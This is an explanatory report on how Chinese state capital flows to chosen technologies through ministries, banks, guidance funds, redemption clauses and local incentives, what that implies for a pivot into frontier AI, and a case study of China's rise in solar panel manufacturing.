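# How fast Chinese state capital can pivot into frontier AI, and what past pivots achieved

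## How Chinese state money reaches a technology

Industrial policy is a government's attempt to build up chosen industries. According to *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the research organisation RAND, China probably spends a larger share of its national income on industrial policy than any other major economy. Since the mid-2000s, Chinese leaders have directed this money to a series of technologies, including solar panels, electric cars, semiconductors and, lately, artificial intelligence. Several of these efforts made Chinese firms world leaders, but they also led to bankruptcies, idle plants and fraud.

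State capital is money that central or local government controls, whether in a budget, a state bank, a state firm or a state-backed fund. A pivot is a large, deliberate redirection of state capital towards one technology. It is unclear how far a pivot could advance China in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both depend on compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models.

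### Who decides and who pays

The Communist Party's top leaders set priorities, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into plans and orders. In 2023 the leadership tightened its control by creating Party commissions for finance and for science and technology, which sit above the ministries.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, works out which industries the country should be in and where the big projects should go. Most of its staff are economists. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), founded in 2008, employs far more engineers and drew many of its people from large firms and trade associations. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes a disagreement between the two around 2010. The usual view then was that old industries should make way for new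 ones, but MIIT argued that new industries grow out of old ones, which supply their first customers and much of their manufacturing skill. MIIT's view prevailed in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, and still shapes policy, so officials try to give a new technology buyers as well as money.

The finance ministry runs the central budget, helps write the tax and purchasing rules, and puts central money into national investment funds. The big state-owned commercial banks supply most company loans, while policy banks such as the China Development Bank finance large infrastructure. Another commission, SASAC, acts as owner of the central state firms, which numbered 100 in July 2025.

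Most of the activity, though, is local. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used language models to sort about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found about 768,000 that set industrial policy. The central government issued 13 percent of them, provinces 45 percent and cities 39 percent, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of the work. Counting documents is a crude measure, since one order from Beijing can matter more than many city notices. But local planning and industry offices answer mainly to their own city or province, so Beijing is much better at setting the agenda than at controlling how it is carried out.

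### The instruments

The simplest instrument is cash, which governments give to firms as grants and to buyers as subsidies. Under the current trade-in programme, a household that replaces an old car or appliance gets a discount at the till, and the local government reimburses the shop. Central funding for consumer trade-ins doubled from about 150 billion yuan in 2024 to 300 billion in 2025 (a dollar is roughly seven yuan), but some cities still ran out of money and suspended the scheme.

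Tax relief costs the budget just as much as direct spending, but the state doesn't have to pay any money out. Firms with official high-technology status pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of the usual 25. Since 2023, every qualifying firm has also been able to deduct twice what it spends on research, which saves a company taxed at the full rate an extra 25 yuan for every 100 it spends. Neither measure does much for a young firm that has no profits to tax.

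Cheap loans often start with the central bank, which refinances part of a commercial bank's loan at a low rate after the bank lends to a favoured type of project. This gives the commercial bank a reason to lend. A 2021 facility for green projects refinanced 60 percent of each qualifying loan, and a 2024 facility offered 500 billion yuan for technology and new equipment. Banks can move quickly when they sense what the leadership wants. In March 2026, as the new Five-Year Plan came out, some large banks were aiming for around 30 percent growth in loans to innovative firms, Paul Triolo noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

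Land works in a similar way, because local governments control its supply and can sell it cheaply to a factory. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), uses the national land registry to measure this discount. It compares plots sold to manufacturers with plots sold to other buyers within a kilometre in the same period. The manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less, as DiPippo and colleagues report. The IMF economists estimate that cash, tax relief, cheap credit and cheap land together cost about 4 percent of GDP a year.

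The state also buys shares through equity funds. Some of these are government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored and meant to draw other money into industries the government has chosen. The best known is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which raised 139 billion yuan for semiconductors in its first phase, which began in 2014. State bodies have also taken stakes of 1 or 2 percent in private internet companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These stakes are small in value but carry special rights such as vetoes and board seats. They matter for AI because private firms lead it, while state firms dominate energy, telecommunications and heavy industry.

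State purchasing gives a technology its first customers. Government departments bought more than 40 percent of the electric cars sold in China between 2009 and 2017, according to The Wire China, and cities took almost all of the carmaker BYD's early models for their own use or for taxi fleets. Since 2025, domestic goods have also had a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. State firms spent about 38 trillion yuan on purchases in 2022, while government offices spent 3.5 trillion.

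Finally, Beijing can tell state firms what to do. China Tower, which builds the country's mobile network, added 412,000 5G sites in 2024. For AI, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that SASAC wants central state firms to speed up work on a national computing network and on clusters of domestically developed computing equipment. State firms also respond without much delay. By late February 2025, weeks after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous abroad, Sinopec and several other large energy companies had installed its models on their systems, according to *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li, 2025).

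In recent years, more of the cost of state support has moved from the government budget to banks, funds and state firms, mainly because local governments are short of money. Their income from land sales collapsed after Beijing curbed borrowing by property developers in 2020. A vice minister of science described the change as a move from a "fiscal mindset" to a "financial mindset". Grants disclosed by listed companies peaked at about 240 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to about 182 billion in 2025, but total support may not have fallen as fast because grants are now a smaller part of it.

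### From a document to a factory

*China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) summarizes the usual sequence: the government signals demand, "local government and private capital fill in gaps", and many ventures fail while some succeed. *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang), based partly on interviews with investors in China, gives enough detail to follow a recent case, humanoid robots.

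In November 2023 MIIT published guidelines that described humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon wrote their own humanoid action plans and set up local funds. Private investors also put money in, partly because a sector that Beijing supports looks like a safe investment. Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker that had been fairly obscure since 2016, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state-backed and private investors. In the first nine months of 2025 Chinese start-ups in robotics and other physical AI completed 610 funding rounds worth roughly 50 billion yuan. Within two years of the guidelines, more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market.

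The NDRC and the energy administration addressed their document on AI in the energy industry to the planning commissions of every province and the relevant central state firms, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). A public declaration of loyalty to a new line is called *biaotai*. After Xi Jinping gave instructions on AI in 2025, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to adopt them, Lingua Sinica reported.

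The robot makers have not yet reached the stage at which most of them fail, but electric car makers have. By Wang's count, about 500 electric car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies began to shrink and competition increased in 2020.

### Why entry is fast and exit is slow

Local officials usually change posts every three to five years. Their superiors grade them partly on investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, and compare them with their peers in neighbouring areas. A new factory improves these measures within a single term, but whether it covers its costs usually becomes clear only under a successor.

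Those rules give officials good reason to copy others. An official who backs the same industry as everyone else won't be alone if it fails, but one who stays out of a boom looks slow. The research on 768,000 documents is consistent with this explanation. It found that cities followed their provinces more closely where officials from more cities were competing for promotion, and where local officials had weaker personal ties to their superiors. The pattern has grown stronger since 2013.

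After a city or province adopted a policy favouring their industry, firms received 6 percent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get a long-term loan, according to SCCEI. Subsidies, cheap land and help with labour costs brought in new firms. But the tools that encouraged broad entry were associated with lower productivity, probably because they attracted weaker companies. Research support and equity investment did better. Cities that entered an industry late and imitated others ended up with smaller, less profitable firms.

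Officials gain very little from closing a firm, which eliminates jobs and tax revenue and draws attention to a mistake. DiPippo and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Chinese cities in which officials steered subsidies and tax breaks towards large, loss-making incumbents, which kept better firms out. The bankruptcy system doesn't help much, because cases are slow to start and local governments have a history of interfering in them. However, the electric-car closures suggest that exit can be abrupt once support stops, and is slow only while local governments are still willing and able to pay.

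Xi himself has complained about the crowding. In July 2025 he asked whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, which Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) treated as an unusual public scolding. In March 2026 the State Council announced a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. How much this will change is hard to say, because promotions still depend mostly on growth. The duplication that Beijing calls waste also helped produce the speed and low costs that made Chinese electric cars, solar equipment and batteries competitive, so a campaign that ends it may slow development and raise costs.

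### Six stages

Claims about how fast China moves often mix up very different events. It helps to time every push by the same six stages:

1. Signal: the leadership or a ministry names the technology as a priority in a public document.
2. Commitment: a government, bank or fund promises a sum of money.
3. Spending: the money reaches firms as a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares.
4. Physical capacity: the plants, power supplies or data centres exist and can run.
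5. Competitive product: customers with a free choice buy the result over foreign rivals.
6. World leadership: Chinese firms are ahead of everyone else.

Humanoid robots went from the first stage to the third in under two years. The number of manufacturers shows how many firms hoped to sell robots, but not whether the robots are any good.

An announced sum belongs only to the second stage. Committed capital is money promised to a fund, paid-in capital is what the fund has received, and invested capital is what it has put into companies. By 2025 commitments to guidance funds had passed 13 trillion yuan, and the funds had invested roughly half of that, according to DiPippo and colleagues. Local governments often pledged capital that they could not deliver. Some headline figures are even less certain. The national venture capital fund launched in 2025 is a 100-billion-yuan fund, and the trillion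 yuan often attached to it is the amount it is supposed to attract from regional and private investors over its lifetime.

Announcements can also understate a push, because an order to a state firm or a cheap plot of land may come with no published sum.

### Waste, fraud and leadership

Waste here means state support that leaves nothing useful behind, as when a plant never opens or soon stands idle, or a firm folds without passing on its equipment, staff or know-how. The best available measure is the share of state-backed firms or capacity that ends up closed or unused. This somewhat overstates waste, because an engineer from a bankrupt carmaker can take what they learned to one that survives. Low profits alone don't count as waste, since a price war can ruin shareholders and still leave working factories. Economists also count as waste money and workers that would have produced more elsewhere.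 Using this broader definition, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that industrial policy lowers China's productivity by about 1.2 percent.

Fraud requires deception or corruption, as when firms invent sales to collect a subsidy or fund managers take bribes or embezzle. Plenty of waste involves no fraud, but the two can be hard to distinguish. Wuhan Hongxin, a semiconductor company that collapsed after receiving large amounts of state money, was unqualified for the job but got the funding because of political pressure and weak oversight.

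China leads in a technology when its firms together hold the largest share of the world market, including sales outside China, and their products are at or near the technical best. High output alone doesn't qualify, because subsidized firms can produce more than they sell. Leadership also doesn't prove that the policy caused it. Beijing often steps up support for industries that are already doing well, so some successes would probably have come anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale. DiPippo and colleagues conclude that state support made a meaningful but uneven contribution to China's technological rise, and that it worked best at speeding up the scaling and spread of technologies that were already commercially viable.

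## Government guidance funds: how they invest and how quickly

Much of the state capital that reaches young Chinese technology companies passes through guidance funds. Most are limited partnerships, a common form for venture capital funds worldwide. The limited partners supply the money, and the general partner manages it and decides what to buy. The sponsoring government usually aims to put in 20 to 30 percent and raise the rest from other investors, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET. Officials call this outside money "social capital", but a lot of it comes from state firms and state banks rather than private investors.

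### From the finance ministry to a start-up

The national venture capital guidance fund, which the NDRC and the finance ministry launched in 2025, is an example of the full chain. The ministry puts money into the national fund, which passes it to three regional funds covering the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each regional fund has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan, according to Wang. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, typically run by private venture capital firms, and the sub-funds buy shares in companies. Other investors add money along the way, which is how the national fund is supposed to bring in its headline trillion yuan. The regional funds have since signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, biotechnology, AI and other fields.

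Money from government funds normally passes through a long chain of investments before it reaches an operating company. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) used China's company register to trace the holdings of 1,863 government funds. They found that 73 percent of the money went into other funds first. They had to go down four layers to link more than 90 percent of the money to companies that make or sell something.

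The two ministries at the top choose sectors and let others choose the companies. They want China to rely less on foreign suppliers, and they can wait because national funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years. City and provincial officials want investment in their own area before their next posting. The sub-fund's manager earns a fee and a share of any profit, and has to sell the fund's shareholdings before it closes. Chinese funds usually close earlier than Western ones. Xiamen's city government (2025) raised the maximum life of some sub-funds to 12 years in *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, and counted this as a relaxation.

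Professional managers are supposed to make the investment decisions, but officials often remain involved. Luong and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zero2IPO, the Chinese data firm behind most research on these funds. It found that finance or state-asset officials had final approval over investments at 29 percent of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee at 25 percent. Wang reports that some state investors still veto or select companies, even when they invest through several intermediaries.

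### How patient money becomes impatient

Two kinds of contract term do most to shorten the time a company gets. One is the local reinvestment requirement, or *fantou*. A city that puts money into a fund requires the manager to invest some multiple or share of it locally, or requires the companies that receive it to bring business back to the city. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many still required 50 percent of their money to be invested locally, down from a usual 70 percent a few years earlier. The requirement works badly where there are few suitable companies. Many regions set up AI funds with hardly any AI firms nearby, and some managers met the quota with projects that barely qualified. Companies also adapt by spending on work that officials can see soon instead of on longer research.

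The other term is the redemption clause, which lets the investor make the company buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a deadline for listing on a stock exchange, or a target for revenue or valuation. Suppose an investor pays 50 million yuan for a stake, with 8 percent simple interest and a five-year deadline for listing. If the company hasn't listed by then, it owes the investor 70 million yuan, probably when nobody else wants to lend to it.

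More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, according to Wang, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Funds that can't repay their own investors have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively, pursuing founders' personal assets. Founders who can't pay end up on a national debtor blacklist. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has added to the pressure by requiring investors to use the right within six months of the missed target. The 80 percent figure covers the whole market, not only deals with state money, but state funds invest through the same managers.

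A redemption clause makes an investment in shares work much like a loan. In ordinary venture capital, investors lose their money if the company fails, and they accept this because a few big successes cover the losses. Under a redemption clause, a founder who fails may lose their house, so it is safer to promise a modest product that will sell within a few years.

The company therefore faces the shortest deadline in the chain. Wang estimates that money with an initial horizon of up to 20 years often reaches the company with a demand for returns within three to five.

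### How much money the funds have

Published totals for government guidance funds differ by a factor of almost three, mainly because they measure different things. A Chinese newspaper report by Yang (2025), *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, gives both the highest and the lowest figures below.

| Trillion yuan | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.19 | Fundraising targets | End of 2023 | Yang |
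| 10.39 | Targets, without infrastructure vehicles | End of 2024 | Wang |
| 7.7 | Committed capital | End of 2024 | Wang |
| 6.44 | Committed capital, without infrastructure vehicles | End of 2024 | Wang |
| 4.5 | Money under management | Mid-2024 | Yang |

The 7.7 trillion yuan is the registered capital of 2,178 funds, some of which are partnerships for building infrastructure, so the 6.44 trillion is a better measure for technology. That is 62 percent of what the funds it covers set out to raise. In early 2020 guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of an 11 trillion target, or 43 percent. They seem to have moved closer to their targets since then, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same funds.

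The amounts the funds have received and spent are harder to determine. The 4.5 trillion yuan under management is probably the closest figure to paid-in capital. Beraja and colleagues give 912 billion dollars up to mid-2023, describing it once as money invested and elsewhere as total capital. At seven yuan to the dollar, this is about 6.4 trillion yuan, almost the same as the committed figure, so it is more likely to be total capital. DiPippo and colleagues estimate that the funds had invested about half of 13 trillion yuan, or roughly 6.5 trillion, but they may be calling "committed" what others call a target. A cautious estimate is that guidance funds have received between 4.5 and 6.5 trillion yuan and invested somewhat less than that in companies.

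### Quick to announce, slow to invest

Governments can announce funds very quickly. The combined fundraising targets of new guidance funds rose from 46 billion yuan in 2013 to 2.99 trillion in 2016, a 65-fold increase, according to Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. The paper draws on Zero2IPO's records and interviews with five people who knew the funds well. By 2021 there were 1,849 funds, but only 26 percent had reached their target and 34 percent had a recorded investment.

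That last figure probably understates how active the funds were. Zero2IPO's records miss some deals, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and the figure counts a tiny county fund the same as a national one. Beraja and colleagues also used the company register, and traced most of the money held by a similar number of funds to real companies. Both findings can be true if a minority of large funds does most of the investing.

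The National Audit Office has also found idle money. In 2018 it checked 36 venture capital guidance funds in 11 provinces, and six had never made an investment. Its 2016 check of 235 funds in 16 provinces put private participation at 15 percent. Luong and colleagues interpret this as the share of funds that had raised any outside capital, while Wei and colleagues interpret it as the private share of the money.

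Some local audits found worse problems. In Shandong, auditors reported in 2016 that funds had put nearly 2 billion yuan into loans and financial products. At a Dalian sub-fund, 11 of 15 projects fell short of expectations, and eight were in court when the fund withdrew. These audits are several years old, and auditors look for problems, so they don't show how common such cases are. But governments have also acted on the problem themselves. In 2021 Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan that it had promised them.

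A fund can also stall because its sponsor leaves. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of the poor province of Guizhou, helped set up a fund for the big-data industry that was supposed to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The provincial leader, Chen Min'er, backed the plan, but he moved to another post in July 2017. By 2021 Wei and colleagues could find no investment by the fund. A private-equity executive told them that Guizhou had too few businesses that needed big-data services, so there were few start-ups to buy into. Large technology companies built data centres there, but the centres mostly stored data for customers elsewhere.

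Even a successful fund takes years to produce results. The central government set up an earlier national venture fund in 2015 with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds started in 2017 with about 18 billion yuan, and three of its portfolio companies listed on stock exchanges in 2020. Although the managers were experienced and the money arrived, the first few listings came five years after the fund was announced.

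### How far the state has replaced other investors

Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20 percent in 2023. Political tension drove some of them out, and many left before a US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology took effect in January 2025. Private Chinese funding also shrank. New financial rules in 2018 cut off its largest source, and Beijing's campaign against big internet companies in 2021 scared investors and made it harder to sell shares abroad. In 2024 venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade.

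State money filled much of the gap. According to Wang, it made up 82 percent of new contributions by limited partners in 2024. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, puts the share at more than 90 percent for 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang's covers contributions of state-owned capital, whereas Chen's covers capital promised by all "state-affiliated" investors in the deals that the data firm Zerone tracks. It is safer to compare Zerone's own figures, which rose from just under 79 percent in 2021 to more than 90 percent in 2025.

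Estimates of the state's share of investment depend heavily on how government ownership is defined. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) counts every investor with even a small state shareholding as government-owned. In its data for 2015 to 2019, about half of all limited partners were government-owned, and on average these invested six times as much as the others. This implies that state-linked investors already supplied more than four-fifths of the money at a time when foreign and private investors were far more active. The state's share can also rise without the state spending more if the market shrinks.

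### Do good fund managers want state money?

Colonnelli and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in 2019. Working with Zero2IPO, they asked 688 fund managers to rate 20 invented profiles of possible investors from 1 to 10. They randomly varied the details, including whether the investor had government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

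On average, government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.11 points. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to giving up nearly 70 million dollars of potential investment. The conversion is rough because it is based on comparing the penalty with the extra 0.15 points that managers gave to very large investors.

The effect varied widely across investors and managers. Ties to the central government lowered an investor's score by 0.33 points, while ties to a local government had no clear effect, perhaps because local officials can help with permits and taxes. Partly state-owned managers didn't mind government investors, but private managers did, especially those with the best records. In a follow-up survey, managers complained mainly about political interference in their decisions.

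If the best managers avoid state money, the state has to work with weaker ones. An investor told Wei and colleagues that leading venture firms have little need of guidance funds, while the lower-ranked firms that want them struggle to raise the matching private money. But both accounts date from before state investors' share of tracked commitments reached 90 percent, so good managers may now take state money because they have no alternative. That would make a pivot easier, though it wouldn't remove the interference.

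### Does the money find good companies?

Beraja and colleagues found that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. AI made up 23 percent of government funds' investment, compared with 21 percent of private funds'. Government money also reached further into poorer provinces, where private funds are rare.

Government funds picked companies with weaker records than private investors did. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had on average produced three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023 the government-backed companies had increased their output by about 500 percent, faster than the privately backed ones, although they still produced less in total. Of the companies that received both kinds of money, 71 percent got government money first. Private investors were most likely to follow when a government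 fund had bought shares directly rather than through another fund.

One interpretation is that officials know promising local firms that outsiders miss. Another is that private investors expect a company with a government shareholder to win contracts and avoid trouble with regulators, which would make it a good investment even if its technology were mediocre. The data can't fully separate the two. Growth from a low base also looks impressive in percentage terms, and Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by keywords such as "big data" and "automation", so most of them are far from frontier AI. They also leave open whether the results were worth the money.

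These findings conflict less with the field experiment than they seem to, because a private manager may dislike having the government as an investor in their fund and still be glad to buy shares in a company the government has backed.

### Herding

In a CSET study, Luong and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that too many funds were chasing the same things. By mid-2019 cities and districts alone had nearly 1,300 funds. One city in central China had almost ten for "strategic emerging industries". An unnamed financial official warned in 2016 that if every province invested in the same industries, there would be excess capacity within three years. Luong and colleagues still judged guidance funds very likely better than handing cash to favoured companies, because at least some professional managers would have their own money at risk.

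Language models are a more recent case. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 of them, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called this a significant waste of resources, especially computing power.

Wang replies that crowding helps the industry even as it ruins investors, as it did with electric cars. The price of using Chinese models through an online interface fell by more than 90 percent. Customers of China's public clouds used the models nearly five times as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* makes the related argument that critics who point to waste in earlier state chip funds overlook how the government has recently begun to manage innovation more as a platform. If that is right, the failure of any one company matters less than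 how the whole field fares.

The reply is convincing for products where each newcomer adds a factory, trains workers and lowers costs for everyone. It is weaker for frontier AI, because 130 developers sharing a limited supply of advanced chips may each have too few to train a leading model. Large private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also took part in the price war, so guidance funds explain only part of the fall in prices.

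Beijing accepts at least some of the criticism. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) set out to stop local governments from using funds to poach companies from their neighbours, and to curb excessive caution by fund managers and interference by officials. The rules also call for funds to coordinate, so that they avoid duplicate competition and don't crowd out private money, according to Xinhua's *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025). In June 2026 the State Council went further, in principle barring counties and urban districts from setting up new government funds and requiring local governments to merge weak or overlapping ones, the credit analyst Wang Jinghua (2026) writes in *从扩规模到提质量*. The State Council document also targets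 loans disguised as share purchases.

Cities can and do still set up funds. *一周产业基金* (Yao, 2026), a round-up of new funds from a single week that month, lists a 22-billion-yuan Beijing fund with a 15-year life, a 1-billion-yuan Wuhan fund for AI and humanoid robots, an AI fund in Xiamen, and a second Wuhan fund whose target industries include chips, AI and robots. The new rules may even encourage some of this. The trial measures on where funds may invest, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), are meant to prevent duplication, but they require every fund to choose industries that the national catalogues encourage. The measures leave room for local specialities, but an official who wants to be safe will probably pick from the national list.

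## Solar panels: from subsidised exports to control of the world market

Chinese firms have probably taken over the solar panel industry more completely than any other world industry. Making a panel takes four steps. Manufacturers refine silicon until it is extremely pure (polysilicon), slice it into thin wafers, treat the wafers so that they turn light into electricity (cells), and wire the cells together under glass. In 2001 China made less than 1 percent of the world's panels, and it now leads at every step. Solar went through the six stages out of order, because the industry had local money and foreign customers years before the central government gave it much attention.

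### Exports first

Chinese scientists who had trained abroad, above all at the University of New South Wales in Australia, founded many of the early solar firms (Nahm 2023, *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?*). Central government research programmes helped attract them home, and cities offered them money. In 2001 Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, put $6 million into a new company called Suntech for 75 percent of its shares. The commitment, the spending and the first plant therefore came at almost the same time. Some founders were not scientists, including Peng Xiaofeng, who had made a fortune from protective gloves before starting the wafer maker LDK in 2006.

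Chinese solar firms' customers were in Europe. Germany improved its subsidies for renewable electricity in 2004, and more Chinese firms entered the industry. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese solar firms' output grew by 76 percent a year between 2004 and 2013. In 2007 China made 1.34 gigawatts of panels but installed only 0.02 gigawatts (a gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor). Trina Solar, one of the biggest makers, earned half its revenue that year in Spain and nearly a third in Germany.

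By 2007 the cells in mass-produced Chinese panels were also at least as efficient as those of foreign competitors. So the industry took about six years to get from Suntech's first plant to the fifth stage, a competitive product, although European subsidies paid for much of the demand.

### The slump and the loans

After the financial crisis of 2008, Spain and several other governments cut their subsidies. Spain's share of Trina's revenue fell from 50 percent to 12 percent in two years.

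Beijing gave its clearest signal only in 2010, when the State Council put solar on a list of seven "strategic emerging industries". Banares-Sanchez and colleagues date the first such designation to the 2001–2005 plan, but Nahm finds little central direction before 2009. The 2010 list encouraged local officials and state banks to keep supporting solar just as the industry was running short of customers. Between 2010 and 2012, state banks reportedly offered wind and solar firms $47 billion in credit lines. The firms had drawn only a fraction of this by the end of 2011, and another estimate puts actual factory loans at $18 billion up to 2012. City and provincial governments often guaranteed the loans.

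There is little public evidence that the interest rates were far below market rates. The banks' leniency probably mattered more. Trina broke the terms of a major loan in both 2011 and 2012, and its bankers waived the breach each time. In 2011 it also got a new $180 million credit line from the China Development Bank. The industry was using just over 60 percent of its capacity in 2009 and just under 50 percent in 2011, yet Trina quadrupled its cell production capacity between 2009 and 2012.

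The United States then imposed tariffs, and the European Union took trade measures. Suntech defaulted on a large debt and went bankrupt in 2013. LDK, which in 2010 had been the world's eighth-largest polysilicon maker by capacity, collapsed in the same slump. It is unclear how much the banks and the cities that had guaranteed the loans lost in total. The 47 billion dollars cannot be used to estimate these losses, because much of it was never lent.

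### A home market, then dominance

Beijing rescued the survivors by creating demand at home. Its main tool was a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of solar electricity set above the ordinary price. The government introduced it nationwide in 2011 and from 2013 varied it by how sunny each province was. Households and firms paid for it through a surcharge on their electricity bills. In 2013 the State Council also raised its 2015 target for installed solar capacity from 21 to 35 gigawatts. The share of Trina's revenue that came from China rose from 4 percent in 2010 to 33 percent in 2013.

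The tariff helped China meet its 2020 installation target three years early, but the fund that paid the subsidies was often short of money and late. Officials cut the rate in the sunniest areas from 0.90 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to 0.50 in 2018. They also reserved some projects for panels that met a minimum efficiency and awarded those projects to the lowest bidder, which rewarded better technology as well as volume. Jeremy Wallace noted in DigiChina's forum that annual installations reached 55 gigawatts in 2021 and 315 in 2025.

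The table below gives China's share of world output. The 2010, 2012 and 2024 figures come from the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *Where the Sun Shines* (2025), the 2001 and 2021 figures from Nahm, and the 2019 figure from Banares-Sanchez and colleagues.

| Year | Polysilicon | Wafers | Cells | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | | | under 1% |
| 2010 | about 25% | | | |
| 2012 | | | 55% | |
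| 2019 | | | | 63% |
| About 2021 | 72% | 97% | 81% | 77% |
| 2024 | 93% | 97% | 92% | about 85% |

Chinese firms were making more than half of the world's solar cells by 2012, eleven years after Suntech opened its plant. Polysilicon took longer because it needs the most capital. Until the mid-2000s, seven American, European and Japanese companies made all solar-grade polysilicon, and in 2010 the three largest producers were still American, German and South Korean. By 2024, nine of the top ten were Chinese. Panel assembly is the least concentrated step, partly because tariffs led Chinese firms to move some of it to South-East Asia.

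These firms are also at the technical frontier. Chinese teams had set no world records for cell efficiency before 2005 but now set almost half of them, according to a summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues for VoxChina.

### How scale lowered the cost

Engineers describe falling prices in industries like this one with a learning curve, which relates the price of a product to the total amount ever made:

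P = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

P₀ and Q₀ are the initial price and cumulative output, P and Q are their later values, and b measures how steeply the price falls. Each time cumulative output doubles, the price falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that between 2004 and 2019 the price of panels fell by 91 percent while the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. Installed capacity is a reasonable stand-in for cumulative output. Solving 173^(−b) = 0.09 gives b ≈ 0.47, and 1 − 2^(−0.47) ≈ 0.28. On average, then, the price fell by about 28 percent per doubling, so a panel that cost 100 dollars would cost 72 after one doubling and 52 after two.

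The learning curve shows that panel prices fell as output grew, but it doesn't prove that the growth in output caused the fall. Lower prices also increase sales, so some of the causation runs the other way. Prices can also fall because makers are selling at a loss, rather than because they have learned to make panels for less. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* reports that the industry's 2026 technology roadmap still finds that the historic curve holds, but recent prices are the result of a price war.

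Part of the saving came from spreading fixed costs over more output. Depreciation accounts for 21 percent of the cost in a polysilicon plant running at full capacity, but 47 percent at half capacity. Firms also learned to waste less silicon when cutting it and to make more efficient cells. Cheap power helped because electricity is over 40 percent of the cost of polysilicon. Much of the production moved to Xinjiang, where coal power is cheap and the US government says silicon producers have benefited from state-directed forced labour.

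The early firms could buy their machines abroad. From 2000 the German company Centrotherm sold complete production lines to Chinese customers, and other foreign suppliers followed. Much of the know-how was built into the equipment, and the returning engineers knew how to improve the products it made. In 2012 the government called for 80 percent of solar equipment to be made in China by 2015. A decade later the ten largest suppliers were all Chinese, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. Export controls make it harder for a newcomer to advanced chips to start by buying foreign equipment.

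### Which subsidies worked

The best evidence on the subsidies comes from a study by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess, Laszlo, Simpson, Van Reenen and Wang. They searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 78 city policies that stated the size of a solar subsidy. The first dates from 2007, and 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one by 2020. Most subsidised installation. Twenty-seven subsidised production, and 12 of these also rewarded innovation, for instance by giving 10,000 yuan to a firm whose research centre won provincial certification. They matched the policies with records of 1,718 solar manufacturers.

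The researchers used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences to compare cities that began subsidizing solar in a given year with a weighted average of cities that never did. They chose the weights so that the solar industries in both groups had followed the same path before the subsidies began, then measured how far the two diverged afterward. A plain comparison of cities with and without subsidies would be misleading, because cities with promising solar firms may be more likely to subsidize them. The estimate could still include the effect of another local change that happened at the same time as the subsidy.

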